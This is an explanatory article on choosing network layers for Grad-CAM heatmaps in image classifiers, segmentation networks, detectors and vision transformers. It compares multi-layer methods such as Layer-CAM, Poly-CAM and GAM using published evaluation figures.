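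HiResCAM also made a large error in the masked VGG experiment, which the unseen-region measure could not detect. Its map was blank over the lowest 136 pixel rows, or 61% of the image, although only 24% was unseen. More than a third of the image was therefore blank even though it could influence the score through the upper five rows of the feature maps. The map was correct at the target layer, where the lower nine rows had no connection to the score. Upsampling caused the error because it places each value over a small block of pixels, while the receptive field behind that value is much larger.

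## Choosing the layer: what the last one shows and loses

A Grad-CAM map describes one layer, usually the last convolutional one. A common objection is that some of the evidence for a class sits in earlier layers. This can mean that the last layer's grid is too coarse to show small details, that each position in the grid mixes information from a wide area, or that some evidence reaches the class score without passing through that layer. These problems have different remedies, and computing plain Grad-CAM at an earlier layer seldom helps with any of them.

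### Small details on a coarse grid

A ResNet halves the resolution of a 224-pixel image five times, so its last feature maps have 7 by 7 positions. Each position corresponds to a cell 32 pixels wide and gets one value in the heatmap. If a square lesion 20 pixels wide is equally likely to be anywhere in a scan, it lies within a single cell in 17% of cases, across two cells in 48% and across four in 35%.

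In the simplest case, the lesion lies within one cell, which has a value of 1, and all other cells have 0. Bilinear interpolation puts the brightest point at the centre of the cell, wherever in the cell the lesion is. The brightness falls to zero over 32 pixels on each side, so the highlight is 64 pixels wide. About 2,300 pixels are above 15% of the maximum, the threshold that Selvaraju and colleagues used for bounding boxes. That is nearly six times the lesion's area of 400 pixels. At a threshold of 50%, the highlight shrinks to about 630 pixels.

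The size of the highlight therefore comes from the grid and the threshold, and is a poor guide to the size of the lesion. A 5-pixel lesion with the same effect on the feature maps would produce an identical heatmap. Two lesions in neighbouring cells with equal values would merge into one bright ridge, because interpolating between equal values gives a constant.

The network may have kept much more detail than the map shows. In ResNet-50, the last layer has 2,048 channels for each cell, and together they can encode that the cell contains a small spot with a sharp edge. Grad-CAM reduces them to one number per cell. Even when the map correctly marks a cell as raising the score, it cannot show where in the cell the evidence was.

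Selvaraju and colleagues encountered this limit when they used Grad-CAM maps as starting points for training a segmentation network. The maps missed some bicycles in one photograph, probably because a 14 by 14 grid is too coarse for such thin shapes. In another photograph, the maps highlighted two people's faces but not their clothes. Selvaraju and colleagues suspected that the classifier relied mainly on the faces. If so, a finer grid would not have added the clothes.

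Earlier layers have finer grids. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) gives 56 by 56 as a typical size for a 224-pixel image. Each cell is then 4 pixels wide, so the lesion would span at least four whole cells in each direction. But the paper describes maps from such layers as often noisy and less specific to the class. Another option is to crop the area of interest and enlarge it before running the network. Enlarging a 112-pixel crop to 224 pixels halves the width that each cell covers in the original image, but the map then explains the network's prediction for the crop rather than for the full image.

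### Positions that depend on a wide area

The receptive field behind each value is much larger than the cell on which the heatmap shows it, and its width follows from the layers before it. A 3 by 3 convolution widens the receptive field by two steps of its input grid. A 2 by 2 pooling layer widens it by one step and doubles the step size for later layers. For the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, starting from a single pixel, this gives

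$$1+\underbrace{2\,(2\cdot 1+2\cdot 2+3\cdot 4+3\cdot 8+3\cdot 16)}_{\text{13 convolutions}}+\underbrace{1+2+4+8}_{\text{4 pooling layers}}=196.$$

Each position depends on an area 196 pixels wide, but the heatmap shows its value on a cell 16 pixels wide. The same calculation for ResNet-18 gives 435 pixels, which is wider than the image. In principle, a bright cell on the left could reflect something on the right.

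Pixels near the centre of a position's receptive field usually affect it more than pixels at the edge, because more paths through the network connect them to it. Rao and colleagues suggest that this more influential central region, called the effective receptive field, may be fairly small in the networks they tested. That makes the locations in a heatmap roughly right in many cases, but doesn't guarantee that they are right for a particular image.

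Neither better upsampling nor better gradient weighting can correct this mismatch, which also caused HiResCAM's error on the masked VGG. Occlusion can test whether the pixels under a bright cell mattered.

### Evidence that goes around the layer

In a sequential network such as VGG, the class score depends on the image only through the target layer. Two images with identical feature maps at that layer would get identical scores, however different their pixels. Edges detected by an early layer can affect the score only by changing later feature maps, so all the evidence behind the score passes through the last convolutional layer, although the heatmap may display it poorly.

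Skip connections change this, because they carry values past one or more layers. Each ResNet block adds its input to the output of its convolutions, so the output of the last block's final convolution doesn't include the input carried around it. This is another reason to compute a ResNet's heatmap from the output of the whole block.

In a DenseNet, the last convolution misses far more. Each layer adds new channels to those from earlier layers, and the head receives them all. In DenseNet-201, the last convolution supplies only 32 of the 1,920 channels that reach the head. *CASE* (2025) compares this convolution with the normalisation layer that processes all 1,920. Maps from the convolution differed more consistently between classes, which *CASE* takes as a sign that selective layers may give more faithful explanations. The comparison doesn't establish this, because a map can differ sharply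 between classes and still leave out most of the evidence.

A U-Net, a type of segmentation network, shrinks the image through an encoder to a coarse layer called the bottleneck, then enlarges the result through a decoder. Skip connections copy feature maps from the encoder directly to the decoder. *Medical Image Segmentation Review* (2022) explains that these connections combine information about meaning from deep layers with local detail from shallow layers.

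Birchfield trained two small networks to label circles and squares, one with skip connections and one without. The overlap between predicted and true areas, divided by their combined area and averaged over the classes, was 0.943 with skip connections and 0.870 without. The skip connections evidently gave the decoder useful detail that the bottleneck had lost, and a heatmap computed at the bottleneck cannot show that evidence. Because the networks were trained separately, the difference in scores doesn't measure how much any one prediction depended on the skip connections.

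Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, adapted Grad-CAM to such networks. A segmentation network produces a logit for every pixel, so they replaced the single class score with a sum over a chosen set of pixels $\mathcal M$:

$$y^c \;\longrightarrow\; \sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal M} y^c_{ij}$$

They tested this on a U-Net trained on street scenes and found the bottleneck more informative than layers near the output. Maps from the first layers showed edges, and those from later decoder layers looked more and more like the segmentation. At the bottleneck, the map for "sky" was brightest on a tree, which may be useful context for recognising sky. The bottleneck map can show such context, but it misses what the skip connections carry. A late decoder layer receives that evidence too, but its map mostly repeats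 the output.

Object detectors have several branches to find objects of different sizes. In *Explaining YOLO* (2022), Kirchknopf, Slijepčević and colleagues used a small detector with two detection heads, each with its own final layers. They traced each detected object's box back to the head that produced it and computed Grad-CAM from the feature maps beneath that head. *G-CAME* (2023) takes its target layers from the branches of Faster R-CNN, which has four for different object sizes.

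The default layer can be the wrong one for some objects. MMYOLO's *Visualization* documentation page describes three output layers for the detector YOLOv5, but its Grad-CAM demonstration uses only the last one, which serves large objects. If the detector finds a small object through another output layer, that object's score doesn't depend on the last layer, so the gradient there is zero and a map for that object alone would be blank.

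### Why earlier layers usually give poor maps

Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, so it can separate a dog from a fence only if different channels respond to them. This is often true in the last layer, because the features there are specific. An early layer might have one channel that detects vertical edges on both the dog's legs and the fence. If the legs' edges raise the "dog" logit and the fence's edges lower it, the gradient is positive at the legs and negative at the fence, but a single weight can't brighten the legs without also brightening the fence.

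For the same reason, early-layer maps for different classes tend to look alike, since they are different mixtures of the same edge maps. *Weakly Supervised Object Detection with 2D and 3D Regression Neural Networks* (2019) found that, in brain scans, maps from the first layers highlighted large brain structures and did not help detect the small targets. It used the last convolutional layer instead.

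In the original Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues compared maps from different layers of a 200-layer ResNet. Maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" fell on the right animals throughout the last set of residual blocks, but in earlier sets, with finer grids, Grad-CAM failed to locate the chosen class. They saw similar trends in ResNets with 18 and 50 layers. Maps from adjacent layers usually differed little, and the larger changes came where the network reduced the resolution. Moving by one block within the last set is therefore unlikely to change the map much, but moving to an earlier set can make it miss the chosen class.

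Giving each position its own weight solves only part of the problem. *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (2023) says that Layer-CAM, which uses such weights, produces detailed maps at shallow layers, but that the gradients become noisy and discontinuous in deeper networks. Eshghi and colleagues call these "shattered gradients" and report that they affect Grad-CAM in shallow and middle layers. A gradient at an early layer has passed backwards through many ReLUs and filters, and it can change abruptly between neighbouring positions.

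However, *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023) argues that early layers contain finer information about objects, along with more noise. Its Grad-CAM variant, LTGrad-CAM, reduces the noise while still using one weight per channel. Segmentation networks may also differ from classifiers. *Demystifying Brain Tumour Segmentation Networks* (2019) applied Grad-CAM to every internal layer of such networks and concluded that skip and residual connections help the encoder's layers learn spatial information sooner.

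### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM at the last layer explains only the classification head, whereas a method that traces gradients to the pixels explains the entire network. Comparing their heatmaps directly is unfair, because the second task is much harder. Rao and colleagues therefore split the network into two parts:

$$f_{\text{full}}(x)=f_{\text{explain}}\big(f_{\text{pre}}(x)\big)$$

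The first part, $f_{\text{pre}}$, turns the image $x$ into the feature maps of the chosen layer and counts as preprocessing. The second part, $f_{\text{explain}}$, turns those feature maps into class scores, and the heatmap explains only this part. If the chosen layer is the input itself, $f_{\text{pre}}$ does nothing and $f_{\text{explain}}$ is the whole network.

Rao and colleagues applied each method at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer of VGG-11 and ResNet-18, both trained on ImageNet. Besides Grad-CAM and its relatives, they tested Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from a neutral baseline to the input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the baseline.

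For the main comparison they used the ordinary grid test, with four different classes. The network had classified each photograph on its own with a confidence of at least 99%. The score for one photograph is the share of the map's positive values that falls on it:

$$L_i=\frac{\sum_{p\in x_i}A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{p\in x_j}A^+(p)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the photograph whose class the map explains, and $A^+(p)$ is the positive value at pixel $p$. A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map 0.25. Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 maps per method and enlarged those from deeper layers to the grid's full 448 by 448 pixels.

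Grad-CAM located the correct photograph well only at the last layer. At the input of VGG-11, its median score was below 0.25, and the maps seemed to follow edges in all four photographs. This is unsurprising, because Grad-CAM can only mix the image's three colour planes there.

Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient also did badly at the input, where their positive values were nearly as common outside the correct photograph as inside it. But at the last layer, both located the photograph about as well as Grad-CAM did, so much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage over them comes from the layer at which people normally use it.

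Rao and colleagues then blurred the pixel-level maps with a Gaussian filter. On VGG-11, with a filter 257 pixels wide, Integrated Gradients at the input scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last layer, even though Integrated Gradients was explaining the full network. Blurring also made the two methods more likely to succeed and fail on the same images. The rank correlation between their localisation scores rose from 0.34 without blurring to 0.80 with a filter 129 pixels wide. On ResNet-18 it rose from 0.18 to 0.63.

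Blurring helps because many individual pixel values are noise that cancels over a neighbourhood. In a network made of linear layers and ReLUs, the Input × Gradient values over all pixels add up to the logit, apart from constant terms, so summing them locally estimates what each neighbourhood contributed. But the 257-pixel filter has a standard deviation of 64 pixels, which removes the fine detail that might be a reason to work at the input.

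Whether blurring helps also depends on the architecture. It improved Input × Gradient on VGG-11, but did not systematically improve it on ResNet-18 or on a VGG-11 with batch normalisation, which recentres the values between layers. Rao and colleagues attribute this to the recentring, which makes the signs of individual contributions nearly random. Blurring improved Integrated Gradients on both VGG-11 and ResNet-18, so blurred Integrated Gradients is the safer choice.

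The extended study by Rao and colleagues covered every depth of seven networks: VGG-11, VGG-19, ResNet-18, ResNet-152, ResNeXt, Wide ResNet and GoogLeNet. Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient improved steadily from the input to the last layer, but Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM remained poor until close to the last layer.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards using special rules instead of gradients, scored highly at every depth, but its results depended heavily on the choice of rules. The most successful version favours positive contributions, and the localisation score counts only positive values, so the test may overstate how well that version localises.

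These experiments support using the last layer for plain Grad-CAM, and a blurred pixel-level method as a second check that covers the whole network. They don't show that either method can find small details. The target in the grid test was an entire photograph, 224 pixels wide, so a map can score well even if it can't locate a 20-pixel lesion.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches and represents each one by a list of numbers called a token. A 224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches gives 14 by 14, or 196, patch tokens. Most ViTs add a class token, which belongs to no patch. The tokens then pass through a series of blocks. In each block, self-attention lets every token collect information from all the others, and a small network then processes each token separately. These blocks produce no convolutional feature maps, so to apply Grad-CAM, the software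 arranges the patch tokens in a grid and treats each position in their lists of numbers as a channel.

The head of such a ViT uses only the class token. Tokens no longer exchange information after the last self-attention step, so the patch tokens after that step cannot affect the class score, and their gradients are exactly zero. Cheng (2025) points out that these tokens also remain untrained in the last layer for the same reason. Grad-CAM therefore needs a layer before the last self-attention step, such as the normalisation at the start of the final block.

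One can easily choose a layer that comes too late. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses "layernorm_after", a normalisation layer in the last block, and describes reading such layers as common practice. In the usual implementation, this layer comes after the block's self-attention. Grad-CAM works there if the head averages the patch tokens, but if the head reads only the class token, the patch gradients at this layer are zero.

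The fault may not be visible. If the software includes the class token when it averages the gradients, the channel weights will not be zero, and the map will look normal even though the patch tokens it shows could not affect the score.

Even the correct layer shows only part of the evidence. The class token collects information from the patches in every block, and a skip connection carries what it collected earlier past the final self-attention step. A map of the patch tokens at the start of the final block therefore covers only what the class token collects in that block. A map from an earlier block covers more of this information, but its gradients must pass through more layers. Its detail is no finer, since a standard ViT has the same 14 by 14 grid throughout.

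Averaging the gradients across patches is also a problem here, because self-attention weights the patches differently and so gives them different gradients. *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (2023) scales each token's attention score by its relevance to the class, rather than giving each channel a single weight. It gets this relevance from the gradients of the logit at the tokens in the final block, because attention scores alone would leave out the classification head.

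Other transformers need different layers. The Swin transformer has no class token and averages its final tokens, typically a 7 by 7 grid, before the linear layer, so those tokens do have gradients. The pytorch_grad_cam guide *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models* covers ResNet, Swin, ViT, SegFormer and several other designs, but the user has to specify the target layer and how to rearrange the tokens.

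### A procedure for choosing and reporting the layer

For common networks, these are reasonable starting points:

| Network | Target layer | Evidence that bypasses it |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | Last convolution, after its ReLU | None |
| ResNet | Output of the last block, after the addition and ReLU | None |
| DenseNet | Full stack of channels, after the final normalisation and ReLU | None |
| ViT with a class token | Patch tokens at the start of the final block | What the class token collected earlier |
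| Swin | Final tokens, before averaging | None |
| U-Net | Bottleneck | What the skip connections carry |
| Detector with several heads | Feature maps read by the head that found the object | Depends on the design |

For a particular model, the following steps test the choice:

1. Run the network on one image and save the values that the heatmap will use, along with the class score. Then run a very different image, but replace the values at the target layer with the saved ones. If the score matches the first image's score, nothing bypasses the layer. If it differs, some evidence took another route.
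2. Check that the gradients at the displayed positions are not all zero. If they are, the layer may come too late or belong to the wrong branch.
3. Divide the width of the input by the width of the grid and compare the result with the smallest object of interest. If the object is smaller than a cell, the map cannot show its outline or exact position.
4. Compute a second map from a neighbouring block with the same resolution. A large difference is a reason to show both maps.
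5. Fix the layer before looking at the images that will appear in the results. Choosing the layer separately for each image makes it easy to select whichever map looks most convincing.

The report should name the layer exactly as it appears in the code. *Towards Optimal Convolutional Transfer Learning Architectures for Breast Lesion Classification* (2025) averages maps from the "second to last and third to last ResNet50 layer groups". This is more informative than most descriptions, but a reader has to guess whether the count starts at the last residual blocks or at the pooling layer after them. Only the second reading includes the layer that Selvaraju and colleagues recommend.

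A complete description also gives the input size, the grid size, whether the values come from before or after the ReLU, and how the software enlarged the map. An example is "ResNet-50, output of layer4 after the final ReLU, 7 by 7 grid, 224-pixel input, bilinear upsampling." If the map combines several layers, a complete description lists each one and explains how they were weighted.

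## Combining maps from several layers

Early layers have finer grids and the last layer has more specific features, so many methods combine maps from both. The simplest approach is to compute Grad-CAM at several layers, enlarge the maps to the same size and add them. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2019) did this in *Class Activation Map Generation by Representative Class Selection and Multi-Layer Feature Fusion* to restore location details that the last layer's map lacks.

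Simply adding maps from several layers can give a worse result than using the last layer's map alone. *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* tested this on a VGG-16 trained to classify PASCAL VOC photographs, turning each map into an outline and measuring its overlap with the object. VGG-16 has five stages, each a group of convolutional layers with the same resolution. Grad-CAM scored 25.31% at the last stage and between 10.13% and 14.03% at the four earlier stages. Adding all five maps gave 21.57%. A useful combination has to improve the early maps first, or limit where they can affect the result.

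### Layer-CAM

Layer-CAM improves the early maps by giving each position its own weight. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, wanted to locate objects more precisely, and they tested the method on localisation and segmentation. The calculation has five steps:

1. Backpropagate the class's logit to every chosen layer. One backward pass is enough, because it goes through the later layers on its way to the earlier ones.
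2. Set all negative gradients to zero.
3. Multiply each activation by the remaining gradient at the same position.
4. Add up the products over the channels of each layer, and apply a ReLU.
5. Enlarge the maps from the different layers to the size of the image and combine them.

For one layer, this gives

$$L^c_{\text{Layer-CAM}}(i,j)=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \text{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

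Suppose the early channel that detects edges on both a dog's leg and a fence now has an activation of 2 on each. The gradient of the "dog" logit is 0.5 at the leg, −0.5 at the fence and zero elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages these gradients to zero, so the channel disappears from the map. Layer-CAM gives the leg a value of 1 and the fence 0.

HiResCAM, which also multiplies position by position, would give the same result as Layer-CAM here. The two methods differ when several channels respond at one position. If one channel adds 1 to the logit there and another subtracts 1.5, HiResCAM adds the two and gets −0.5, which the final ReLU sets to zero. Layer-CAM discards the negative gradient first and gives the position a value of 1. Its map shows where some feature supported the class, even if the position as a whole counted against the class. On a ResNet's last layer, where Grad-CAM and HiResCAM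 agree, Layer-CAM can give a different map.

Implementations differ in how they scale and combine the maps in the last step. Fernandez's *Source code for torchcam.methods.gradient* includes a scaling function, $\tanh(2M)$, which makes weak values more visible. In a map $M$ that runs from 0 to 1, it raises 0.1 to about 0.20 of the new maximum, and 0.5 to about 0.79. *Combi-CAM* (Faget, Lisani and Colom, 2026) describes Layer-CAM as taking the maximum over the layers, whereas *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* adds the maps. With the maximum, a single noisy layer is enough to create a bright spot, so a description of a fused map should include the scaling and the combination rule.

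### Where the noise in early maps comes from

A heatmap from an early layer can be noisy because the layer's features respond to many kinds of object, or because the gradients give those features the wrong weights. An experiment in *Relevance-CAM* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) helps to separate these causes. It used Grad-CAM's feature maps and still gave each channel a single weight, but computed the weights with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation instead of gradients.

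They then kept only the image pixels in the brightest half of each map and measured how far the class probability fell, where a smaller fall is better. Every method kept the same number of pixels, so a map could not score well just by being bright everywhere.

| Network and layer | Grad-CAM | Relevance-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, second of four stages | 74.91% | 39.02% |
| ResNet-50, last stage | 23.13% | 21.53% |
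| VGG-16, third of five pooling layers | 85.43% | 72.25% |
| VGG-16, last pooling layer | 23.15% | 22.42% |

On ResNet-50, changing the weights removed nearly half of the drop at the early layer, so the gradients caused much of the problem there. Lee and colleagues also plotted the weights at the second-to-last stage. The gradient weights were noisy and similar across channels, and in a photograph of a fish, even the channel with the highest weight did not pick out the fish. The relevance weights were still higher for a few channels that did pick it out.

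On VGG-16, better weights helped much less, which suggests that its early features are not very specific to the class. Even on ResNet-50, the early Relevance-CAM map did worse than the map from the last stage. Early layers can contain class-specific information, but that doesn't mean they produce better maps than later layers.

*Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* filters the gradients instead. Its method, LTGrad-CAM, keeps only the gradients above a chosen percentile of the positive values in each feature map. A percentile of 0 removes only the negative gradients, and a percentile of 20 also removes the weakest fifth of the positive ones. The method then averages the remaining gradients into channel weights as usual and adds the maps from all five stages.

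| Method | PASCAL VOC photographs | Surface defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, last stage | 25.31% | 25.73% |
| LTGrad-CAM, five stages, percentile 0 | 26.87% | 33.01% |
| LTGrad-CAM, five stages, percentile 20 | 28.34% | 35.37% |
| Layer-CAM, last stage | 26.14% | 20.50% |
| Layer-CAM, five stages | 30.83% | 28.92% |

The figures measure overlap with the marked object or defect. On the photographs, most of the recovery from plain addition's 21.57% came from removing the negative gradients. On the defects, raising the percentile helped at first but then removed useful features too. The best range was similar for training and test images, so a user can choose the percentile on training images if some of them have outlines.

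The method assumes that larger gradients are more important and less noisy. But a small gradient can matter if the activation is large, and a large gradient can still be noisy. The experiments show that truncation improves outlines, but they don't rule out that the gradients it removes affected the score.

### Poly-CAM: filtering early maps with deep ones

In Poly-CAM, the deep map decides which regions can be bright, and the early layers add detail within them. Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *POLY-CAM*, start with an ordinary map from the last layer and work backwards one resolution at a time. If $M_l$ is the weighted sum of the feature maps at layer $l$ after a ReLU, and $P_{l+1}$ is the combined map so far, the next map is

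$$P_l=\text{LNorm}(M_l)\odot \text{upsample}(P_{l+1}).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication position by position. LNorm, or local normalisation, divides each value by the mean of its block, which covers the same area as one position of the deeper map.

Suppose one position of the deep map has a value of 0.8 and the early layer has the values 3, 1, 0 and 0 in the corresponding block. Their mean is 1, so LNorm leaves them unchanged, and multiplying by 0.8 gives 2.4, 0.8, 0 and 0. The mean of the block is still 0.8, so apart from the smoothing caused by interpolation, Poly-CAM has only moved brightness around within the block. If the deep map had been 0 there, the whole block would be 0, whatever the early layer's values were.

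Without LNorm, a strong edge anywhere in the image would keep its full strength. When Englebert and colleagues removed LNorm, the maps highlighted only a few high-contrast details such as eyes and beaks.

Poly-CAM finds each channel's weight without gradients, by showing the network only the part of the image where the channel is active, by hiding that part, or by doing both and combining the two effects. This avoids gradient noise but takes far more computation than Layer-CAM, which needs one forward and one backward pass. The five layers that Englebert and colleagues chose in VGG-16 have 1,472 channels, so measuring both effects takes nearly 3,000 runs of the network per image. For ResNet-50 it takes about 7,800.

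Englebert and colleagues compared single layers with combinations on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They inserted pixels into a blurred image in order of their brightness in the map, and separately removed them from the original in the same order. The score is the average class probability during insertion minus the average during deletion, so higher is better. The table shows results for weights based on both showing and hiding. In the "combined" columns, each row also includes all the deeper layers.

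| Layer | VGG-16, alone | VGG-16, combined | ResNet-50, alone | ResNet-50, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| One resolution earlier | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Two earlier | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Three earlier | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Four earlier | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.39 |

On VGG-16, combining layers clearly beat using an early layer alone, and most of the gain came from adding one earlier layer. On ResNet-50, a single layer one resolution earlier scored 0.39, the same as all five layers together. With the other two ways of computing weights, the full combination beat that single layer by 0.01 and 0.03. For a ResNet, one well-weighted map can therefore provide most or all of the measured benefit. This doesn't hold for plain Grad-CAM, because its weights are much worse at earlier layers.

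Poly-CAM scored 0.46 on VGG-16, against 0.40 for Grad-CAM and 0.44 for Layer-CAM. Zoom-CAM, which combines gradients and activations from all layers, also scored 0.46, so Poly-CAM's thousands of extra runs gave it no advantage over Zoom-CAM on this network. On ResNet-50, Poly-CAM scored 0.39, Zoom-CAM 0.37, and Grad-CAM and Layer-CAM both 0.35.

Combining layers can also make a map less stable. Englebert and colleagues changed the images very slightly at random and recorded the largest change in each map. On ResNet-50, the largest change was 0.021 for Grad-CAM, 0.059 for Layer-CAM and 0.066 for Poly-CAM. All three were far more stable than Integrated Gradients, at 0.530, but the fine detail in a fused map is still less trustworthy than its broad shape.

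### GAM and small objects

Gradient Activation Maps (GAM; Barkan, Caciularu and colleagues, 2021) combine layers more simply, by normalising the maps from the last few layers and averaging them. To make each map, GAM sets negative gradients and activations to zero, multiplies the two position by position and sums over the channels. When the activations come after a ReLU, this is the Layer-CAM formula. Barkan and colleagues also tried taking the maximum, multiplying the maps and weighting them differently, but the plain average worked best.

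They applied the same averaging to Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. On DenseNet-201, using a second layer meant combining a 14 by 14 map with the 7 by 7 one. The table shows the heatmaps' percentage overlap with human-drawn bounding boxes on ImageNet, for all images and for the 10% with the smallest objects.

| Network and method | All images, one layer | All images, two layers | Smallest objects, one layer | Smallest objects, two layers |
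|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-201, GAM | 54.9 | 56.9 | 23.4 | 33.0 |
| DenseNet-201, Grad-CAM | 52.4 | 50.3 | 21.3 | 17.4 |
| DenseNet-201, Grad-CAM++ | 54.9 | 47.7 | 22.6 | 11.5 |
| ResNet-101, GAM | 55.9 | 57.1 | 26.1 | 33.4 |
| ResNet-101, Grad-CAM | 47.8 | 47.2 | 23.2 | 22.7 |
| ResNet-101, Grad-CAM++ | 55.0 | 53.8 | 26.2 | 23.9 |

Adding a second layer helped GAM most on small objects, where a coarse cell can be larger than the target. It made the other two methods worse because they still use one weight per channel. A third layer added little to GAM in the paper's examples and measurements.

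Barkan and colleagues also multiplied each image by its map and measured how far the probability of the correct class fell. For the smallest objects on ResNet-101, adding the second layer to GAM raised the overlap from 26.1 to 33.4 but barely changed the fall in probability, from 21.02% to 20.52%. If the two-layer map was tighter, this is still a modest success, because it preserved about as much of the probability with less of the image.

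### Scattered clues in Combi-CAM

Combining layers seems especially attractive when the evidence is spread over a scene. Faget and colleagues studied a network that estimates where a photograph was taken, a task in which a landmark, the surrounding buildings and the vegetation may all matter. Their method, Combi-CAM, computes plain Grad-CAM at the end of each of the network's 32 blocks, enlarges the maps and adds them up.

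In the maps for an aerial photograph of Paris, the Eiffel Tower became prominent from block 22 onwards, and the highlighted area spread out in later blocks. Block 22's map also had the highest value of any map. Faget and colleagues conclude that blocks 22 to 29 contribute more to the decision than the last block does.

The heights of the peaks don't support this conclusion. A contribution of 10 at one position produces a peak of 10, but the same contribution spread evenly over ten positions produces a peak of 1. The last block's map was broad, so we would expect a low peak. The blocks also run one after another, so whatever block 22 detected could affect the result only through the last block. Because Combi-CAM adds the maps without normalising them, the blocks with the highest values dominate the sum.

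The evidence for Combi-CAM consists of example images. For a photograph of an Eiffel Tower replica in Madrid, the network wrongly predicted Paris, and the map concentrated on the tower. For a replica in Las Vegas, which the network located correctly, the map also included the surroundings. Faget and colleagues suggest that the network did not use the surroundings in the Madrid photograph. They could have tested this by covering the tower and checking whether the prediction changed.

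The Combi-CAM paper also prefers its method to Layer-CAM because it highlights more of the meaningful regions. But buildings have many edges, and early layers respond to edges, so a map could highlight more buildings even if the network didn't use them. The examples give a good reason to try several layers when clues are scattered, but they don't show that the additional regions affected the estimated location.

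### Adapting the last layer's map to each image

*One Size Doesn't Fit All* (November 2026) introduces ADAPT-CAM, which tries to get better maps without using earlier layers and adjusts its settings to each image. It first calculates how strongly the class score responds to each channel, and reduces the influence of channels where this response changes quickly. It then uses the positive gradients and the local contrast, which is measured over a window whose size depends on how widely the evidence is spread. Finally, it ranks the channels and gradually reduces the weights of the lower-ranked ones.

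ADAPT-CAM changes only the channel weights. Its final map is still a weighted sum of the last layer's feature maps, with one weight per channel, so it can't have a finer grid than that layer and can still brighten positions that the head ignores.

*One Size Doesn't Fit All* uses four measures on 500 ImageNet images. Insertion and deletion add or remove pixels, as in the Poly-CAM test. Average drop is the fall in class probability when only the highlighted part of the image remains, and average increase is the percentage of images in which the probability rises instead.

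| Measure, on ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | Best other baseline | ADAPT-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.508 | 0.523 | 0.530 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.093 | 0.088 | 0.084 |
| Average drop (lower is better) | 54.1% | 41.2% | 19.1% |
| Average increase (higher is better) | 7.9% | 12.8% | 25.8% |

The gains in insertion and deletion are small, about the size of the standard errors. The large gains are in the two measures on which maps with large bright areas score better, so these gains may partly reflect a broader map. Average drop also depends heavily on the details of the test. Grad-CAM's average drop on ResNet-50 is 54.1% here but 23.13% in Lee's experiment, so these values are comparable only within one study.

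In a separate test on DenseNet-121, removing the adjustment for quickly changing responses raised average drop from 10.92% to 17.48%, and removing local contrast raised it to 18.46%, so both parts contribute to the score. The comparison includes no method that combines layers, so it doesn't show whether better channel weights can replace a finer grid.

*One Size Doesn't Fit All* also reports gains on two vision transformers, using the patch tokens after the final block. Those tokens have zero gradients if the head uses only the class token, as is common, so either these networks had a different kind of head or the tokens came from a different layer.

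### New evidence or sharper outlines

If all the evidence passes through the last layer, combining maps from several layers can add no evidence except detail that the last layer's *map* has lost. In a U-Net, a map from a decoder layer can also add evidence carried by the skip connections.

Poly-CAM is designed to sharpen the last layer's coarse map. Averaging its final map over that layer's cells roughly recovers the coarse map, so Poly-CAM's higher scores must come mainly from how brightness is arranged within those cells. Layer-CAM, GAM and Combi-CAM can brighten places that are dark in the last layer's map, and these could be missed evidence or noise. In Lee and colleagues' photograph of a magpie beside a bar, for example, Relevance-CAM highlighted only the bird at the last two stages, but at the second stage it began to highlight the bar as well. The map alone doesn't show whether the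 bar helped the network.

Overlap with an outlined object can't settle the question, because a map that included the bar would score worse even if the network had used it. Insertion and deletion scores are more relevant, but they also reward fine detail. In Poly-CAM's comparison on ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients had a much better deletion score than Grad-CAM (0.16 against 0.31) but a worse insertion score (0.52 against 0.65). Removing scattered pixels can disrupt a prediction even when those pixels alone can't support it.

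A more direct test is to cover only the regions that are bright in the combined map but dark in the last layer's map, and record the change in the class's logit. The control is to cover regions of the same size and texture that are dark in both maps. If the first change is consistently larger over many images, the combined map shows evidence that the last layer's map doesn't. If the changes are similar, the new highlights are probably noise.

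A second comparison tests the effect of resolution by averaging the combined map over the last layer's cells and enlarging it in the same way as the original map. If the averaged map still does better than the original on the insertion and deletion tests, the remaining advantage comes from ranking the regions better. If the advantage disappears, the improvement came from detail within the cells. Repeating the combination with equal weights for all the early channels tests whether that detail is specific to the class. If this version scores just as well, the early layers contributed only generic edges and textures.

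### When to combine layers

Combining layers is most useful when the target is smaller than a few cells of the last layer, or when the map will be used as an outline for segmentation. It is less useful for deciding which of two large objects the network relied on. Englebert and colleagues found from an ordinary last-layer map that a fracture classifier was probably relying on the plaster cast. They needed Poly-CAM's finer map only for another X-ray, where one large highlight contained both a bone fragment and irregularities in the bone's surface, and they had to distinguish the two.

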